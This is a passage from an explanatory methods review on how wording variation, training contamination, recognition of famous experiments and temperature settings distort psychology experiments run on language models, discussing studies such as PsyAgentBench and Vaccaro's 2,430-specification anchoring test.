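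Researchers can also create a difference between conditions by accident. If the conditions share a limit on the combined length of prompt and response, the model has less room to reason in the condition with the longer prompt, and any difference in results may come from the limit.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Michelle Vaccaro combined many of these choices in a single anchoring test, which she describes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. She crossed the following options:

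- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three anchor distances (high, medium and low)
- three ways of delivering the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text, or mentioned incidentally)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or drop them)

Combining these choices gives 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher might defend. The anchoring index was below 0 in some and above 1 in others, while Vaccaro puts the typical human range at 0.3 to 0.6. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they move away from the anchor.

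Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems. With 84 ways to pick three of the nine models and 270 combinations of the other choices, researchers could write 22,680 different three-model papers. Some of those papers could truthfully report that all three models anchor like people, and a reader would take that as a sign of robustness.

Vaccaro presents the test as an illustration of how much results can vary and does not claim that it shows whether models anchor. The full range of results also reflects different kinds of choices. The outlier rule affects only the analysis, and both rules apply to the same answers, so the 2,430 specifications rest on 1,215 sets of answers. Most explanations of anchoring predict that results will depend on how the anchor is delivered and whether the model knows the answer, so differences from these sources are findings about anchoring.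 Only variation among versions that should be equivalent counts as sensitivity to wording.

### How many prompts an experiment needs

Suppose that a researcher writes k prompts that pose the same problem in different words, and collects n answers to each. Every answer then has three parts: the overall average that the researcher wants to know, a shift caused by the wording of that prompt, and a random difference between answers to the same prompt. If the shifts have a standard deviation of τ and the random differences have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is

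√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Suppose researchers sample k prompts independently from the possible wordings and collect n independent answers to each. The variance of the overall mean is then τ²/k + σ²/(kn), where τ is the standard deviation of the mean answer across prompts and σ is the standard deviation of answers to the same prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 1, a thousand answers give a standard error of about 0.30 if they all come from one prompt and 0.10 if they are split evenly among ten.

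| Prompts (k) | Answers per prompt (n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 |

A researcher who uses one prompt and leaves out τ, the standard deviation between prompts, would calculate a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, and report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.06. The correct interval is ±0.59, because a thousand answers to one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt but little information about how the model responds to the problem in general.

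At temperature 0, repeated answers hardly differ, so σ is close to zero and only the number of prompts matters. The same can happen at higher temperatures. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4, in various political roles, whether it was fair for a store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. At temperature 1, they collected 100 answers for each combination of role and price. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

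In an experiment with two conditions, τ is how much the effect varies across wordings, not how much the answers vary. If one wording raises estimates by ten points under both the high and the low anchor, the difference between the two conditions stays the same. Each wording should therefore appear in both conditions.

The formula holds only if the prompts are a random sample of the wordings the researcher cares about. Twenty light paraphrases of one text will make the estimate of τ too small. A claim about language models in general also has to allow for differences between models and between questions, which the formula leaves out.

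The same formula applies to people. If a thousand people all read the same story about a marketing manager, the τ²/k term is as large as it would be with one person, although τ may well be smaller for people than for models. The fairest comparison would give people and models the same twenty wordings.

### Noise around a trait, or no trait?

A model whose answers change with the wording may still have the trait being tested, because some human biases are effects of wording. Knipper and colleagues give the example of two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Someone who prefers the second has reacted to the words, since the first succeeds 89% of the time. Psychologists call this a framing bias because the reaction goes in a predictable direction and recurs with other stories. The test is whether the effect persists through unrelated changes, such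 as a new label or a different story.

Researchers have to consider the average effect together with its spread across wordings (τ). Suppose the effects follow a bell curve. If the average anchoring index is 0.4 and τ is 0.1, practically every wording shows anchoring, and the variation is noise around a stable tendency. If the average is 0.1 and τ is 0.3, about 37% of the wordings reverse the effect, so it would be misleading to describe the average as a disposition.

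Results can vary widely across prompts and still follow a pattern. If a model follows an anchor only when the prompt calls it reliable, the variation shows that the model uses evidence. But no theory of human judgment predicts an effect that depends on whether the prompt uses round or square brackets. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for a model's reaction to wording, because the reaction may be the same every time. If so, a company that reuses one prompt gets the same shift each time, regardless of the average across other prompts.

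Some effects survive rewording. Horton and colleagues repeated the snow-shovel experiment in ten languages, in ten new settings (such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday), and with ten adversarial versions meant to produce different answers. They report that the effects of price and political role were robust. They tested GPT-4 and also used it to write the new settings and adversarial versions, so wordings written by people might have been a harder test.

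Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe their results as robust because four families of bias had the same order of strength in all three models. But they measured each family differently and warn that the sizes are not comparable across families, so the order may result from how each family was measured.

The researchers also looked for biases in the activations of Llama and Qwen, the numbers these models compute as they process text. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, with over 99% accuracy, whether a model had read a biased prompt or a control prompt. But only the control prompts contained an instruction to be objective, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had just detected that instruction. They then added a sentence of guidance to both prompts, endorsing a mental shortcut in one and warning against it in the other. Accuracy was still about 98%, but the classifier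 may have detected the difference in guidance rather than a bias.

Finally, the researchers altered the model's activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, and the share of biased answers fell. Altering them in random directions reduced it about as much, with no statistically significant difference in any of eight tests. Almost any disturbance to the model may therefore reduce biased answers, much as an irrelevant change in the prompt can.

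### Preregistration and specification curves

Running many versions of an experiment and reporting one is an old problem in psychology. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions of an experiment with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one false positive is 64%. In a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 36% of the repetitions had statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals.

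Psychologists adopted preregistration to limit how much researchers' choices can change a result. Researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro proposes a version for experiments on models, in which researchers would specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. They would also report how many prompts and models they had already tried. They could still explore, as long as they labeled the results as exploratory.

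To make a specification curve, a researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and plots all the results from smallest to largest, showing the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether an effect appears in almost every combination or only with certain models or prompts.

The economist John Horton doubted that preregistration would work for AI experiments. In the first version of the paper on simulated economic agents, which he wrote alone, he argued that registries work because experiments are costly to run, and he found it hard to see the benefit when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds" (Horton, 2023). He preferred that researchers publish code that anyone can rerun with different wording.

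Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense was the only thing that discouraged researchers from searching for a result. She points out that reanalysing published studies is also nearly free, yet registries for systematic reviews are now widely accepted. Published code lets others repeat the final version, but it doesn't show which prompts the researcher tried first.

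The two sides have since moved closer. The conclusion of the 2026 revision no longer contains Horton's objection. Horton and colleagues now warn that it is easy to "prompt hack", which means trying prompts until one gives the desired answer. They recommend testing many prompt variations and publishing all code.

Horton's doubt is still partly justified. A researcher can run a model experiment in an afternoon and register it the next day. Doing the same with human participants would cost far more. Vaccaro's question about earlier attempts is useful only if researchers answer it honestly. If the model is still available, cheap reruns also help critics, who can try wordings that the original researcher left out. GPT-3, which Horton used in 2023, is no longer available.

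Preregistration also can't make one prompt representative. If a researcher registers a single prompt and collects a thousand answers, nobody can accuse her of picking the best result, but her standard error is still 0.30 with the values above. Vaccaro therefore suggests preregistering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results.

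## Training contamination and recognition of the experiment

Contamination is the presence of an experiment's materials or results in a model's training data. It can make a result misleading even when researchers sample wordings carefully. Textbooks, lecture notes and websites describe the wheel of fortune experiment and the Linda problem in detail, usually along with the results.

### What a model may have learned

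Contamination can push a score up or down, depending on what the model learned.

| What the model learned | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact items | The text of the Linda problem | None by itself, but the text may bring the rest with it |
| The correct answers | The percentage of African countries in the United Nations | Hides a bias |
| The published human result | People estimated 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65 | Produces the human effect on the original items |
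| The general script | A majority gives a wrong answer and the participant goes along with it | Produces the human effect even on new items |

A model that has learned the answers to a trivia quiz gets more questions right, so its overconfidence score falls. Jhang notes that knowing the answers also hides anchoring. Knowing an experiment's published finding instead makes a model more likely to show the bias, because language models continue text and an account of a famous experiment usually continues with its result.

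Contamination could explain both why GPT-3 got the Linda problem wrong and why it gave the accepted answer to Wason's card task, because texts about these problems usually include the common error as well as the solution.

### Memory for questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of psychological tests models have memorized. The researchers gave 21 models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks based on four popular questionnaires about personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

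In one task, models were given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number and had to write the item. The researchers scored how closely each answer matched the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.31, while a plain definition of the trait that the item measures scored 0.32, so the typical model showed no memory of particular items. GPT-5 scored 0.56. In another task, the models had to fill in an item's missing keyword. They succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

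The models did much better on tasks about scoring. When they matched items to the traits those items measure, they scored 0.94 out of 1 on average, while random guessing among five traits would score 0.2. When asked to choose answers on a five-point scale that would produce a particular score, they missed the target by 0.45 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random choices. GPT-5 missed by only 0.10.

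Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but the scoring tasks may only require an understanding of English. Someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can tell that an item about being "reserved" concerns extraversion, and can guess how an extravert would answer it. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline. Scores on newly written items about the same traits would be a better one, because any advantage on the published items would have to come from memory. The best evidence so far that models memorized items is for GPT-5 and a few others.

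A model that can hit a target score on request, wherever that ability comes from, could also produce the score that a study seems to expect. Han and colleagues didn't test whether models do this without being asked.

### Recognizing a study without reproducing it

Two projects from 2026 found little sign that models match people best on the studies they recognize. We would expect that pattern if models reproduced human results by recalling the study.

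In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. To check for contamination, they showed models without internet access the materials from published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. For each of the three models they analysed, how close the model came to the right title was not significantly correlated with how well its answers matched people's (the correlation was about .1).

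Recalling a title is a demanding test, though, because a model could learn a finding from many textbooks and blog posts without learning the original paper's title.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic studies on ten models and gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that its data and the human data supported the same conclusion. They tested recognition with two models on two of the studies by asking for the names of the researchers or the paradigm.

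| | Side-effect study: recognized | Side-effect study: agreement | Trust game: recognized | Trust game: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

In the side-effect study, people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one. Both models reproduced this almost perfectly, although gpt-oss-120b hardly ever identified the study. In the trust game, where a player decides how much money to give a stranger who may return some of it, both models usually recognized the experiment but did not behave like its participants. In a test with four models, rewriting the materials or replacing names with general descriptions lowered agreement by at most 5.2 percentage points.

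These results are evidence against the simple explanation that models give the human answer because they recognize the experiment. Liu and colleagues argue that any remaining contamination would raise the models' scores, so the true gap between models and people can only be larger than the one they measured. That would follow if models had learned only the human results, but they may also have learned the correct answers, which would make them less like people. In one of the 12 studies, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Textbooks explain that the logical solution is 0, but most people pick a much higher number. If a model has learned that solution, contamination will make it match people less well.

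A reasoning model's written steps may show more directly whether it recognizes an experiment. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, found that 386 of 1,000 reasoning texts by Qwen3-32B mentioned psychological research unprompted. It reports that the model chose the experimental option about as often in these texts as in the others. About half of the mentions were of "cognitive load theory", which may be only a stock phrase.

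### People who know what the experiment is about

Psychology students often take part in experiments, and some have read about the one they are in. A psychologist can ask participants afterwards whether they had seen the problem before and exclude those who had. A researcher testing a single model can't do this, because excluding the model would leave no participants.

People can also work out a study's purpose from the study itself. In 1962 Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that suggest to participants what the researcher expects. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 people in which Mummolo and Peterson told participants the hypothesis. Doing so did not change the effects. People may not care whether the researcher is right, or may not know how to help.

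Developers train assistants to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. A sentence that names the experiment could therefore affect a model much more than it affects a person, and in at least one case it did.

### How PsyAgentBench separates the explanations

Bose's benchmark PsyAgentBench, released in September 2026, reruns classic experiments in several versions that differ in what the model could recognize. In the named version, the system prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the blind version, the same task looks like routine work.

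Bose crossed this with two versions of the task. The textbook version used the original problem, and the invented version kept the problem's structure but changed the details. Strings of made-up symbols replaced the lines in the Asch experiment, and invented commodities replaced real quantities in the anchoring questions. Each combination also had one of three persona settings: no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly"), or a disagreeable one, described as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

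This gives 12 combinations per experiment. Bose ran each with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items, and released 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Bose left two experiments, on false consensus and reciprocity, out of the main results because their designs didn't work with models. The Asch experiment used three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B. The others used only gpt-oss-120B.

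The table gives that model's results without a persona. The human figures are approximate values that Bose took from earlier research.

| Effect | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of wrong answers copied) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing (difference in sure choices) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
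| Sunk cost (difference in continuing) | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The same model's effect ranges from zero to twice the human size, depending on the experiment and on what the prompt reveals. A single average for "bias" would therefore hide almost all of the variation in this table.

### Conformity on request

In Solomon Asch's experiment, a participant was asked which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was obvious, but several people secretly working with Asch had just given the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer too on roughly 37% of such trials. In Bose's version, the model read the wrong answers of five scripted participants before answering.

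gpt-oss-120B copied the wrong answer in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, but in none of the 120 trials of the blind version. The two Llama models copied it in less than 1% of trials in every version without a persona.

The blind result rules out a general tendency to follow a majority on easy questions more than about 3% of the time. With only 120 trials, it cannot rule out a lower rate. Confusion about the task is also unlikely, because gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. A researcher who had tested only the named version would have reported that this model conforms more than twice as much as people do.

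It is harder to tell whether the model recalled Asch's result or treated the word "conformity" in the prompt as an instruction to conform. Replacing the content with invented symbols cut the conformity rate to 39.2%, so the textbook details mattered, but much of the effect remained without them.

Bose also compares conformity before and after the change of content, using prompts that named the experiment and assigned the agreeable persona. Llama 3.3 70B's conformity rate fell from 46.2% to 3.8%, which suggests that its conformity depended on memory of the textbook version. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which Bose takes as a sign of a more general mechanism. But without the persona, the change of content cut gpt-oss-120B's conformity by more than half. The persona's sentence about valuing group harmony comes close to telling a model to agree with the group, whatever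 the content. The small drop with the persona may therefore show only that gpt-oss-120B follows this instruction more reliably than Llama does.

### When the answer wins and when the script wins

By contrast, the anchoring effect doesn't depend on naming the experiment. With every persona, and whether or not the prompt mentioned anchoring, the median anchoring index was 0.000 on known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities.

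The named textbook version is the most informative case because gpt-oss-120B gave the correct answers there instead of showing anchoring. The model therefore does not reproduce the published finding whenever it recognizes the experiment. In the Asch experiment, it also had the correct answer but gave the wrong one. Since having the correct answer did not consistently prevent the human effect, no general rule can predict the direction in which contamination changes the results.

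This may be because the Asch experiment is easier to act out than anchoring, since it only requires repeating what the others said. To act out anchoring, someone has to decide how far to move a number she already knows. Bose's data can't test this explanation.

### Framing on new content

The textbook framing problem concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other version describes the same options as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. Most people choose the sure option when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths.

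When the prompt did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B almost always took the sure option in both versions of the problem, and the two rates differed by only 0.020. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option 99.4% of the time in the first version and 37.5% in the second, a difference of 0.619. On an invented problem about a logistics failure, the difference grew to 0.787.

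Exact recall of the textbook result can't fully explain the effect, because the effect was no weaker on new content. Knowledge of the general pattern that people gamble to avoid losses fits the result better, since a model can apply it to any story. The label in the prompt could also have acted as an instruction to respond to the framing.

The increase from 0.619 to 0.787 is weak evidence in any case, because Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented one. The roughly 160 answers per version measure those two scenarios well but provide little evidence about textbook and invented scenarios in general.

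The disagreeable persona reversed the effect in the named versions, to −0.319 on the textbook problem and −0.456 on the invented one. The instruction to be comfortable disagreeing may have led the model to answer against the expected result.

### No sunk-cost effect

People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. Those who have already invested are about 35 percentage points more likely to go ahead than those who haven't. For gpt-oss-120B, this difference was exactly zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most two points in the other three.

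Naming an experiment is not enough to produce its famous result. The sunk-cost effect is about as well known as the framing effect, but it did not appear in the versions that named the experiment.

The null result is weaker evidence about whether the model is prone to the bias in harder cases. Bose's text states that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. This nearly gives the correct answer, and a model that follows the statement will score zero. Real managers must judge the prospects themselves, and past spending may distort that judgment.

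### Refusals as missing data

The fifth experiment tested favoritism in minimal groups. Psychologists sort people into groups by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and ask them to divide money or points between members of the groups. People tend to give more to their own group.

With gpt-oss-120B, the main finding was how often it refused to take part.

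| Version | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, blind | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook groups, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented groups, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Bose almost missed this. The refusals contained curly apostrophes, which the software didn't recognize, so it first counted them as unreadable answers.

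Refusals distort comparisons in the same way as dropouts from a study. Bose measured favoritism as the difference between the points for the two groups, divided by the total, so it can range from −1 to 1. In the named textbook version, it was between 0.21 and 0.25 both without a persona and with the agreeable one. But the average without a persona excludes nearly a quarter of the trials because the model refused to answer. If the model had given everything to its own group in those trials, the average would have been about 0.4, and if it had given everything to the other group, slightly below zero. Neither extreme is likely, but the recorded answers alone don't establish which group the model favors.

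Comparisons between versions are even less reliable, because the share of missing answers differs between them. Both personas sharply reduced refusals, so a difference in favoritism between personas could come from answers the model would otherwise have refused to give. Bose suggests that giving the model any identity may make it more willing to divide points by group. A prompt that assigned only a name would test this.

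Naming the experiment raised refusals for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and lowered them for invented groups formed by a coin flip. Bose proposes that the label made it clearer that the coin-flip task was a harmless exercise. Each change was about nine points, only just over twice its standard error if the trials were independent, so the pattern needs another test.

### How far the results reach

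Four of the five experiments used a single model from 2025, and all five used a single temperature, 0.7. The Asch label made no difference to the Llama models' results, so the findings don't generalize to all language models. Newer models may also recognize an unlabeled experiment more easily, which would make the blind version less effective at hiding it.

The larger problem is that the label both identifies the experiment and, by including a word such as "conformity", suggests what to do. Bose acknowledges this and proposes giving models the wrong label, for example telling a model in the conformity task that it is in a study of anchoring. If the model still copied the majority, any mention of a psychology experiment might be enough to cause the copying. If it stopped, something about the correct label must matter.

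Even then, a researcher wouldn't know whether the name "Asch" or the word "conformity" caused the effect. Two more labels could help separate them. One would mention a replication of Asch's line experiment without using the word "conformity". The other would keep that word but credit the experiment to an invented psychologist. The effect should appear mainly with the first label if the model is recalling the published study, and mainly with the second if it is treating the label as an instruction.

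### Old problems in new words

Rewording a famous problem is the most common test for contamination. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this with the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They asked 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, whether diverting it was morally permissible, whether they would divert it, and whether they would act in an equivalent story about an airplane crash.

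Schelb and colleagues found that only two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, were consistent across all three stories, favoring action every time. Qwen2.5 72B always diverted the trolley but acted in only 46% of the airplane cases. Aya-23 35B diverted the trolley 30% of the time and always acted in the airplane story.

However, one of the three versions is about whether the action is permissible, while the other two are about what to do. A person can consistently believe that an action is permissible and still not want to take it, so the two questions about what to do are the fairer comparison. Four models always chose to act on both, including two that had mostly called the action impermissible. The large differences in other models' answers show that the story matters, but those models could have learned the standard answer to the trolley problem or could be sensitive to wording. Consistency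 doesn't rule out contamination either, since a model could apply a memorized answer to both stories.

A sharper test changes the meaning of an item while keeping almost all of its words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) altered a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of behavior from earlier research. In one, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". In the study, 374 people and four models rated how ethical the actions were on a scale from −4 to 4.

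People's average rating of cutting the beard rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's hardly moved, from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all 30 descriptions, the changes shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.4. The shift was about 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on millions of answers from psychology experiments.

GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated .99 with people's on the original descriptions but .53 on the altered ones, so the first correlation is weak evidence that it judges as people do. The model seems to have responded to familiar wording. It need not have memorized these particular items, because to "cut the beard off" an elder may be a hostile act in most of the texts it learned from. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may handle the altered sentences better.

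### New items and later data

The simplest remedy is to write new items, which prevents a model from recalling the exact text. If the items concern obscure or newly combined facts, as in Sun and colleagues' study, memorized answers also become less likely. But new items don't prevent a model from recognizing the general script, because a new story about a disease or a logistics failure is still recognizably a framing problem.

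*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models for rating words, recommends searching a model's training texts when the developer has published them. For commercial models, it suggests using data that are unlikely to have been in the training set, or that appeared after the model's stated cutoff date, though it warns that outsiders can't verify that date. Using a recently published study also protects only against memory of that particular study, because a new framing experiment can still follow a script from 1981.

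### Models that predate the experiments

A more radical solution is to use a model trained only on text that predates the experiments. Several research groups have built such models. The largest listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text that stops at 1930. Others use text that stops in 1913, 1900 or 1875. Asch, Tversky and Kahneman published their experiments decades later.

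*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking a current model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. Its own experiment measured how talking with either Talkie or a current model changed 240 people's views of the past.

If a model like Talkie, whose training text predates research on framing, showed a framing effect, it could not have learned the effect from the published finding or the scripts of later experiments. The effect would have to come from something else, such as how people wrote about gains and losses at the time. This would be stronger evidence against contamination than any rewording of the original problem can provide.

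A negative result would be much harder to interpret. Talkie is less capable than current models and, as Yakura and colleagues note, worse at staying coherent in long conversations, so it may fail to understand the task. They also point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, so a comparison with a current model would mix the effect of contamination with those of size, ability and training. Knowledge from after the cutoff can also leak into a historical model. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to convert scanned pages into text, because such systems can insert present-day facts. Any later training that teaches the model to hold a conversation requires the same care.

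### When the new version measures something else

Any remedy that changes the task can also change what the task measures. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known anchoring question is about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. It wouldn't work with Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, before the United Nations existed. A researcher could ask about the League of Nations instead, but the training text might contain more or less information about that answer than people have about African membership of the United Nations, and anchoring depends on how much the respondent knows.

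This problem is most severe with Bose's invented commodities, because they remove all partial knowledge along with the memorized answers. The jump in the anchoring index therefore doesn't show that contamination had been hiding a bias of that size. Invented symbols may likewise be harder to compare than lines. The Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol trials even without a misleading majority, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none.

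A small edit can easily change an item too much. One of Schröder and colleagues' altered items describes closing the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". Participants also disagreed more in their ratings of the altered items, which suggests that some were unsure how to interpret them. Such items can test whether models notice a change in meaning, but they would not work in a test meant to preserve the original construct.

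The best check is to give the new version to people. If they show about the same effect as on the original, the new version probably still works as the same experiment, at least for people. None of Bose's invented versions has passed this check. The check is practical, since Wu and colleagues recruited 521 people online to repeat 15 of their converted experiments. Their average answers matched the original human data more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. R² (the share of variation two sets of answers have in common) was .84 for the people and .62 for Gemini.

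Even if people show the same effect in the old and new versions of an experiment, the new version may not be equally suitable for a model. People who have never heard of Asch may find the task equally unfamiliar with lines or with symbols, while a model may recognize one version and not the other. But if the effect disappears in people too in the new version, a model's score of zero there is no evidence that contamination caused its score on the old one.

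## How sampling settings define the participant

A researcher who has written new items in many wordings still has to decide how to sample answers from the model. The main setting is temperature, and changing it can enlarge, shrink or remove an effect while the model stays the same.

### What temperature does to an effect

For every possible next token i, a model computes a score zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

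pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even likelier, and higher ones even out the differences. Dividing by zero is impossible, so "temperature 0" is a convention for always picking the token with the highest score.

When a model has only two possible answers, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks the sure option with probability 0.9 when a problem describes lives saved, and 0.6 when it describes deaths. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. At temperature 2 they become √9 = 3 to 1 and √1.5 ≈ 1.22 to 1, or probabilities of 0.75 and 0.55.

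| Temperature | Sure option, lives saved | Sure option, deaths | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

At temperature 0 the effect disappears because the sure option is the more likely answer in both versions. If its probability in the deaths version had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, temperature 0 would have produced an effect of 1, the largest possible. Researchers often choose temperature 0 to make their results repeatable, but on a question like this it turns a graded tendency into an all-or-nothing response.

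The calculation is exact only if the answer is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so the formula no longer predicts how the final answers will shift.

### Why no setting is the human one

Temperature 1 only preserves the probabilities that training produced, and people have no equivalent setting, so it isn't a neutral choice. A researcher could instead look for the temperature at which a model's answers vary as much as people's do, but that temperature depends on the model and the measure. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far answers moved in meaning at each step and how widely they spread overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to people on step size at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90, but matched their overall spread only at 0.60. GPT-4o didn't match people's overall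 spread at any temperature.

Some models' answers vary too little for raising the temperature to help. An answer with a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1 still has a probability of about 97% at temperature 2. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes a word-association test in which the measure of variety averaged 38.4 for 100 people. At temperature 2, it was 33.8 for a Mistral model, 27.5 for a Llama model and 2.6 for a Qwen model. Raising the temperature also made the models' answers less typical of people's.

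Temperature can determine whether a study counts as a successful replication. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory experiments on business decisions. For one of them, the models had difficulty reproducing the human result at the default temperature but reproduced it at a higher one. Raising the temperature until the human result appears is equivalent to rewording the prompt until it appears.

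Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for many recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature, as Opus 4.7 did. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports a similar error from GPT-5 nano, which accepted only a temperature of 1. This is likely because developers tune reasoning models to write long chains of steps under particular settings, and unusual settings could disrupt those chains.

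Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for a web-development framework, warns that Gemini models, and DeepSeek models when reasoning, ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. A researcher could therefore report a temperature without knowing that it had no effect.

Researchers can still set how much effort such a model puts into reasoning, but no formula links effort to the probability of an answer. Defaults also change between versions. Opus 5 uses a separate reasoning phase by default and Opus 4.8 does not, so if researchers send both the same request, they change both the model version and whether it has a reasoning phase.

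### What a thousand answers are a sample of

Suppose a researcher collects 500 answers to each version of the framing problem at temperature 1 and gets the expected rates, 0.9 and 0.6. The usual formula gives the difference of 0.30 a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.026

What this number means depends on what the thousand answers represent.

If the responses came from a thousand people, the standard error of 0.026 would measure uncertainty about the average effect in the population those people came from. If one person had answered a thousand times, it would measure uncertainty about the effect in that person alone. A researcher making claims about people in general would then have a sample size of 1 and couldn't calculate a standard error, because one person provides no information about how much people differ.

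The answers can also be repeated draws from one fixed distribution. This best describes separate calls to a model, because the model computes the same 0.9 each time, whereas a person would get bored or remember her last answer. Lin accepts that such draws may be independent given the model and prompt, but not in the way that answers from different people are. If the developer makes token probabilities available, a single call per version can give the 0.9 and the 0.6 without sampling error.

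When answers are draws from a fixed distribution, statistical significance means very little, because two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. Model calls are cheap, so researchers can collect enough answers to detect even small differences. With about 40,000 answers per prompt, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, whatever caused it. Collecting too few answers is also a problem, especially at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B about whether to refuse a request agreed with the verdict from five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

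Treating repeated answers from one model as separate participants is pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends deciding in advance which unit the claim is about, such as the model, the prompt or the session, and counting those units.

### Small spread, large effect

Human answers vary because people differ from one another and because the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Repeated answers from one model vary only in the second way. If 90% of people choose the sure option, nine in ten might always choose it and the rest never do, or everyone might choose it nine times out of ten. Researchers would have to ask each person more than once to distinguish these cases. A person's two answers would always agree in the first case and would agree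 82% of the time in the second, which is the only case possible with separate calls to one model.

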